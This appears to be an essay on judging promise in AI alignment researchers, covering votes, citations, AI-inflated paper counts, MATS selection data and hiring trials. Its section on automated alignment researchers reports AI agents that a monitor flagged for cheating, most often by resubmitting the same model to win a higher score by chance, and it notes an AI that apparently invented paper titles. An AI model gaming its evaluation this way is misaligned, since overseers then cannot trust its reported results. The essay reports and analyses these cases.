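Forum votes arrive within days and cover work that never goes to a conference. But readers can vote for a post because it is clear or entertaining, or because they agree with it, and most will not have checked the experiments. Few readers may be able to judge a long technical post. There is little evidence on whether votes predict later usefulness, so a high score is mainly a sign that a post interested the forum's readers.

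Adoption by AI developers is closer to the purpose of alignment research. If a company runs a test on every new model, someone there probably finds the results useful. But outsiders often can't see which methods a company uses, and companies may adopt research for reasons that have little to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives may discourage companies from studying or publicising problems that could hurt their products. A method that makes a chatbot more reliable for customers may therefore spread faster than one that gives a reason to delay the chatbot's release. Developers also can't yet adopt solutions to problems that only future systems will have.

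Experts can judge unpublished work, failed experiments and problems that don't exist yet, but they disagree about quality even when they know the work well. A survey run alongside the 2021 NeurIPS experiment asked co-authors to rank papers they had written together. The co-authors disagreed about which paper was better roughly a third of the time.

Researchers also disagree about what alignment means. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two largely separate communities. One concentrates on deception by AI systems and risks to human survival, and the other on present harms such as social bias. A panel from one community might therefore rank the other's best work low, and the two communities will cite different papers most often.

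Two experts can disagree about a paper's value even if they agree about everything in it. Suppose one paper offers a way to detect AI systems that secretly work against their developers, and another makes chatbots slightly harder to misuse. Both experts think the first is worth 10 points if such systems appear and nothing otherwise, while the second is worth 1 point either way. They will rank the papers differently if one expert thinks such systems have more than a 10% chance of appearing and the other thinks the chance is lower.

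| | Expert who thinks such systems are 50% likely | Expert who thinks they are 2% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the detection paper | 5 | 0.2 |
| Value of the misuse paper | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the two experts' scores would put the detection paper first, but that ranking would mostly reflect who was on the panel. Asking the experts separately whether the work is sound and whether the problem matters would at least show where they disagree.

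### What AI tools do to output counts

AI tools have made it easier to write papers, so the same number of papers may now represent less work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scientists who began using language models to draft manuscripts produced 23.7 to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The study also found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper but had become a sign of a worse one.

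The increase is hard to attribute to the tools. Researchers usually infer whether a scientist uses a language model from the wording of their papers, so scientists with more papers have more chances to be identified as users. If a detector flagged a random 10% of papers, it would identify 10% of authors with one paper but 65% of those with ten. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers, found more signs of AI-modified text among first authors who post preprints more often.

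Counting scientists as users from the date of their first flagged paper can also bias the comparison, because they were by definition publishing at that moment, perhaps during an unusually busy period. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this kind of selection after critics challenged the earlier result, and defends the association. Even if the association is robust, it doesn't show how much of the additional output is useful research.

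Differences are larger for AI tools in general, which include older methods for analysing data. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But well-funded and ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, so these differences do not measure how much the tools help any one person.

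The same study found that research using AI concentrated on a narrower range of topics, especially those with plenty of data. If this also happens in alignment, output will grow fastest on problems that already have good benchmarks. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more positive. It found that AI adoption was associated with newer ideas and more citations, though the results depended on how researchers used it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for changes in the language, structure and topic variety of papers since language models became common, and concluded that the models' effect on science as a whole remains limited. This could be true even if individual scientists are producing more papers.

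AI can introduce errors into the counts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of the field posted on LessWrong, listed three outputs for one research group. A member of the group commented that an AI model seemed to have invented the titles. The links were correct, but no papers or posts had those titles.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also do some alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. In a later and larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users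 what they want to hear).

For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents then saw their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

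If a model started at 40% and reached 85%, the method closed 45/60, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method needed to do reasonably well on every benchmark to get a high score, because closing 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of about 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each method. Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested the proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

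The people never saw their results and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents tested about 150 methods per fault. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that AI can find promising methods for humans to refine. Revision was especially valuable because a method scored zero if it damaged the model's general abilities. No human idea scored above zero on three of the seven faults, but an agent whose method failed could try another.

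Choosing the best of many noisy results also makes the agents look better than they were, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would seem about 8 points better than it was. Luck can't explain everything, since the agents' leading methods also improved on the untrained models in tests that the agents had never seen. But the size of their lead over people is uncertain. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. When it compares the best method from each side, the agents' lead is much smaller, at 20%.

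Chen and colleagues add that their paid human participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who may have more time and resources at leading companies. In a further test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the published literature, so this doesn't mean that human research was unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same approach, which built on earlier human work.

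The study also shows that an output count can mean little when AI does the writing. The agents documented 1,601 methods in short papers, each with an abstract and at least five references. That is more than two thirds of the number of safety papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

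The agents could measure their progress with benchmarks, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks in the field are hard to check, and that automated research on them could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. AI could greatly increase the number of papers on these tasks without anyone knowing how many are right.

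## Which findings help to judge promise in alignment?

People who hire and fund alignment researchers can't rely on counts of papers, but they still have to judge promise, a person's expected future contribution. A finding from an older science can help them if its cause also operates in alignment. For example, professors at prestigious departments publish more. If that is because the departments choose stronger people, a professor who leaves for a small alignment charity will probably keep doing well, but if it is because the departments pay for students and postdocs, the advantage will end when the professor leaves.

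MATS (2026) tested some predictors directly by comparing what the training programme knew about applicants with how they did after admission. Its main measure is mentors' ratings of each fellow's subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The evidence is weak because most comparisons cover 55 to 100 fellows, all of whom had already passed selection, and mentors were often rating people they had chosen themselves.

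### Applying the findings

Researchers who publish a lot early tend to keep doing so, either because people differ in lasting ways or because early success brings resources. Both probably happen in alignment. Finishing projects and noticing mistakes matter in any experimental field, and a good first paper helps someone win a fellowship that pays for the next one. A strong early record should therefore predict later output under either explanation. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* supports this. In two cohorts, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records contributed most to predicting who would publish afterwards. The full models ranked a fellow who published above one who didn't about 75% of the time. They would probably do worse with new applicants, because MATS tested them on the same people it had used to build them, and one cohort had only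 21 members.

A prestigious doctorate predicts academic jobs much better than it predicts output, partly because universities value the name. Alignment employers say they care less about it. Anthropic says applicants to its fellowship don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks technical applicants for experience in machine learning and software engineering. Employers may still favour famous universities in practice, but once a selector has read someone's work, the name of their university probably adds little evidence of their promise.

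Students of future prizewinners do better than others, but they may have been better to begin with, and a mentor can also help with introductions. Introductions seem to matter in alignment too. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, 123 former fellows who answered a voluntary survey mostly credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV rather than with teaching them skills. Having a well-known mentor may therefore be a better predictor of a fellow's next job than of the quality of their research.

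A mentor is more useful as a source of information. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation about a third of a point higher out of ten than those without one. They rated fellows with a referee from academic machine learning about half a point lower. The analysis covered 86 fellows in one cohort, and selectors may have admitted some people with impressive academic references despite weaknesses elsewhere. Knowing that a fellow had a safety referee also didn't improve the prediction once MATS included its reviewers' scores. The analysis looked only at who the referees were, so it doesn't show how useful their letters were.

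Hot streaks in older sciences often consist of several papers from one project. The same could easily happen in alignment, where a new dataset or method can lead to a series of papers within months. A selector should therefore not assume that a person will repeat their best year.

It is hard to tell from joint work who did what, especially for people leaving alignment fellowships. Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and fellows then choose from these and shape them with the mentors. Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and selects his own MATS fellows. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), he describes his main role as lending them his research taste, including his judgement about which problems to choose. A fellow's first paper may therefore show that they can carry out a project, but not that they can find a good one. Work they do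 alone or with other co-authors helps to show whether they can also find good projects.

Selectors are better at spotting weak candidates than at ranking strong ones, because they see little of each person's work and disagree about quality. Both problems exist in alignment. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. These figures are too high, because with nine pieces of information about 55 people, even random numbers would account for about 17% of the variation. The standard correction lowers them to roughly 0, 23% and 12%. MATS concludes that selectors may be able to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

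Human reviewers still did better than a simple automated method. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from human reviewers accounted for 16 to 18% of the variation in ratings. An AI model also sorted each applicant's skills by level of expertise, and counts of those skills accounted for about 5%, little more than chance would produce. This comparison left out the more detailed scores that MATS's full automated system uses.

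A standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how well they did there. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between test scores and mentors' ratings. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The case for doing so is weaker than these correlations suggest, because selectors had used the scores in admissions, which can hide a real relationship among those admitted.

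In the table, the last column gives the confidence that the advice is right for alignment, not how well established the original finding is.

| Predictor | Is the mechanism present in alignment? | What a selector should infer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early output | Probably, whether it is ability or accumulated advantage | Good work is a point in favour; a short record says little | Moderate |
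| Doctoral prestige | Partly; employers say they give it less weight | Very little once there is work to read | Moderate |
| Mentors | Selection and introductions, yes; the effect of teaching is unclear | Ask what the mentor saw, and ignore the mentor's fame | Low to moderate |
| Hot streaks | Probably, especially several papers from one project | Don't project the best recent year into the future | Moderate |
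| Teams | Yes, and mentors often supply the idea | Find out what the person contributed | High |
| Selectors' judgements | Yes, with more disagreement about what counts as good | Use them to reject weak applications, not to rank strong ones finely | Moderate to high |

### Estimating promise from two papers

The Q-model gives a rough idea of how much weight a short record deserves. Suppose an applicant has written two papers with three times the typical impact for their field and year. This is a geometric mean, so one paper might have twice the typical impact and the other four and a half times. Among the physicists in the original study, the variance of log impact was 0.21 between researchers and 0.93 from luck. The reliability of two papers is then:

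(2 × 0.21) / (2 × 0.21 + 0.93) = 0.31

On a log scale, we should expect 31% of the applicant's lead to last, so the best estimate of the lasting factor is 3^0.31, or about 1.4 times the norm. With ten papers of the same standard, the reliability is 0.69 and the estimate is 3^0.69, or about 2.1 times the norm.

The estimate from two papers is also very uncertain. The applicant's lasting factor has nearly a one in five chance of being below the norm. Someone with ten papers at only 1.7 times the typical impact would be equally promising, and the estimate would be less uncertain.

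These variances come from physicists with careers of at least 20 years, and they may not hold for people entering alignment. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the variances.

| Assumption | Reliability of two papers | Estimated lasting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same variances as the physicists | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Twice as much variance between researchers | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Twice as much variance from luck | 0.18 | 1.2 |
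| Both papers share all their luck | 0.18 | 1.2 |

Applicants to an open programme may well differ more from one another than physicists who lasted 20 years do, which would make two papers more informative. But luck may matter more in a field where topics gain and lose popularity quickly, and a newcomer's two papers often come from one project with one mentor. In all four cases, most of the apparent lead disappears from the estimate.

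### What older sciences don't prepare selectors for

University scientists also depend on equipment, but some alignment research needs AI models that only one company has. That company's researchers can study a model before its release, and outsiders may be unable even to repeat their experiments. Computing budgets also vary. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows $24,000 for computing and Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for four months, but someone working alone may have no such budget. Selectors should therefore ask what resources an applicant had and, where possible, compare people who had similar resources.

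Much of the work doesn't need special access, though. According to an advertisement for the fellowship, Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public services. An outsider with enough money could attempt similar projects. For the same reason, a good fellowship paper is only indirect evidence of how someone would use a company's unpublished models.

Careers in alignment are short, so differences in output partly reflect when people started. Of 42 fellows from one MATS cohort, 26 had published after about two years. In a later cohort, 12 of 87 had published after about six months. Few alignment researchers have a record long enough to qualify for the large studies of persistence in older sciences.

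Researchers may also abandon an agenda before anyone knows whether it would have worked. Nanda told applicants in 2025 that he had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering AI models, which had been a goal of his field. He now preferred to study their high-level properties or use interpretability for practical tasks. If others follow him, good papers on the old goal will get fewer citations. In the Q-model, this would count as bad luck, but a selector can still check whether the experiments were sound.

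How someone left a research agenda may also help in judging their promise. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS lists knowing when to drop a line of research as part of research taste. A selector could ask an applicant what result would have made them stop earlier. Researchers who move far from their earlier work usually have less impact, so changing direction isn't a merit in itself.

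The value of alignment work can depend on assumptions that experts dispute, such as how likely AI systems are to deceive their developers. MATS describes its process as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. This lets specialists judge work that the programme's staff don't know well. But if the advisers share a mistaken assumption, they may choose mentors who share it, and those mentors may choose fellows who do too. The programme might then never admit people who look promising only under a different assumption, so its own results wouldn't reveal the mistake. Including selectors who disagree about the main risks would reduce this danger.

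### How alignment employers choose

Alignment employers say they want evidence that someone can already do the work. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that leaders of AI safety organisations strongly advised applicants to make their work public. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers wanted a strong track record, but a few impressive projects could replace years of experience.

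*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, a personal post by someone who ran hiring for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains the reasoning by comparing two applicants with similar training. Both have ideas for interpretability projects, but the second has also spent three months on one and published the code. The project shows that the second applicant has technical skill and can finish what they start, and suggests that they enjoy the work. Three months is short compared with years of education, but the project is much more informative about the applicant's suitability for this particular job.

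Several employers and programmes also set their own tests. The *Careers* page of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, lists paid tests and a short trial at its office.

| Employer or programme | Stated steps |
|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027, experimental research | Written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test; one or two tests of research taste and coding; references for some applicants; mentors rank applicants, often after interviews and further tests |
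| Nanda's group at MATS, 2025 | A research problem taking 12 to 20 hours; a five-week paid phase for about 32 people, ending in a two-week project in pairs; about eight continue |
| Anthropic's fellowship, 2026 | References, technical tests and interviews, and a discussion of research |
| METR | Some combination of a coding test, paid take-home tasks, interviews and an office trial of about two days |

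These descriptions of what the organisations do contain little evidence that it works. The Apollo hirer had run 70 to 100 interviews in a year and found them surprisingly informative. He also says that when other people got jobs he had applied for, they were clearly a better fit. But an interviewer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so experience alone can't correct mistaken rejections.

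### Records or trials?

The best argument for relying on academic records is that they cover far more work than any trial. A paper may reflect a year of choosing a question, recovering from failed experiments and responding to criticism, whereas a take-home test lasts a few hours. The evidence that early output predicts later output also comes from hundreds of thousands of careers. No comparable study has followed people who took alignment trials.

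Records also take little time to use. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. If every applicant had spent 12 hours on a research problem, they would have spent about 26,000 hours, or 220 for each offer. Long unpaid tasks also favour people with free time.

AI tools are a newer problem for trials. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes a test that Anthropic used to hire performance engineers, who make AI models run faster. Claude Opus 4 did better than most human applicants in the time allowed, and Claude Opus 4.5 later matched the best of them. Hume replaced the test with unusual programming puzzles. Early results were useful, but the puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did.

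Similarly, MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants judged a hypothetical research direction. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64 points, the same as applicants in the top grade, so their scores alone would have made them look like some of the best candidates.

Employers differ on whether applicants should use AI in tests. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks candidates to complete take-home tests without AI unless told otherwise, whereas Nanda encourages applicants to use it because they would use it on the job. Allowing AI makes a test more realistic but makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the applicant.

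The best argument for trials is that some people with no record to judge would do excellent work, and a committee that requires papers will reject all of them. Nanda says that five of the eight fellows in one of his cohorts had little experience of interpretability but were doing very well. Hume reports that several of his team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and that the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. These examples include only people who passed, so they can't show how many good people failed.

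Trials can also give everyone the same problem, time and tools. That removes much of the advantage of a well-funded laboratory or famous mentor and avoids the difficulty of dividing credit among co-authors. A selector can also see how someone responds when a result turns out to be wrong, which usually isn't visible in a finished paper. In ordinary jobs, work samples predict performance moderately well, though research trials might predict it better or worse.

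Short tests seem too noisy to replace other evidence. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared applicants' overall application scores with their results on a five-hour research-engineering test designed outside MATS. The correlation was 0.05 among 87 people, but all of them had already passed several rounds of selection, which would weaken any relationship. Nanda's application task takes 12 to 20 hours, and he still calls his assessment of applicants "super noisy".

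Using both a record and a trial is usually sensible. Combining two imperfect measures helps most when their errors differ. For example, if each correlated at 0.3 with later performance but not with the other, the best combination would correlate at 0.42 with performance. MATS's research-taste scores had almost no correlation with its application scores, so they could add information in this way. The taste scores predicted which applicants mentors wanted to work with about as well as the application scores did, but MATS doesn't yet know whether they predict research performance.

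A trial is most useful when a candidate has published little. An employer has little reason to set a basic research task for someone with ten good papers on the same kind of problem. For someone with two papers or none, a paid project lasting a few weeks could greatly change the employer's estimate of their promise. Selectors could use a short task to decide who gets a paid project, as Nanda does, so that having no publications doesn't exclude anyone at the start.

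### A study the field could run

Alignment programmes could find out which of these methods work, but they would need to record separate scores for every applicant's past work, references, interviews and trials before making decisions. They should also record how much computing power each applicant had used and whether they had access to unpublished models. Otherwise, later analysts might mistake good resources for good judgement.

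The study would then have to follow rejected applicants. MATS accepts only about 4 to 7% of applicants, so we can learn little from its fellows alone about how well a predictor would work among all applicants. The study should also keep following people who leave the field, because leaving is one of the outcomes selectors want to predict.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants for a place, compared with 6.2% of new ones. The returning applicants might have improved, or the strongest rejected applicants might have been the most likely to try again. MATS couldn't tell which, because it asked applicants only whether they had applied before. Linking their old and new scores would be easy and would help to settle the question.

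Following more people would also let a study detect weaker correlations. The table gives the smallest correlation that a study would detect four times out of five, using the usual test of statistical significance.

| People followed | Smallest correlation usually detected |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 |
| 120 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.13 |
| 2,200 | 0.06 |

One MATS cohort is therefore too small to test most predictors, because their correlations are probably below 0.35 among people already selected. A random sample of 500 applicants would be much more informative.

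The outcome also needs a better measure than papers or mentors' ratings. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in its mentors' four ratings, so the separate scores add little. Reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans don't solve the problem either. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, they correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.06 to 0.23, and hardly at all with later publications. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS proposed standardising mentors' evaluations, which would make them easier to compare, but mentors would still know whom they were rating.

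Independent experts could instead rate each person's best two pieces of work after two years and again after five, without seeing names, employers or application scores. Eligible work should include software, forum posts and negative results, and raters should score its quality separately from the importance of the problem. Raters will recognise some well-known work and should report when they do. With 500 people, two pieces each and two raters per piece, one round would require 2,000 ratings. At an hour per rating, that is about one person-year of work, spread across many experts.

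Even with this design, admitted applicants may do better because of the mentoring, money and connections the programme gives them. To measure that effect, mentors could fill their last places by drawing lots among applicants they consider about equally good, then compare those who got in with those who didn't. If ranking strong applicants is largely guesswork, drawing lots would do the programme little harm.
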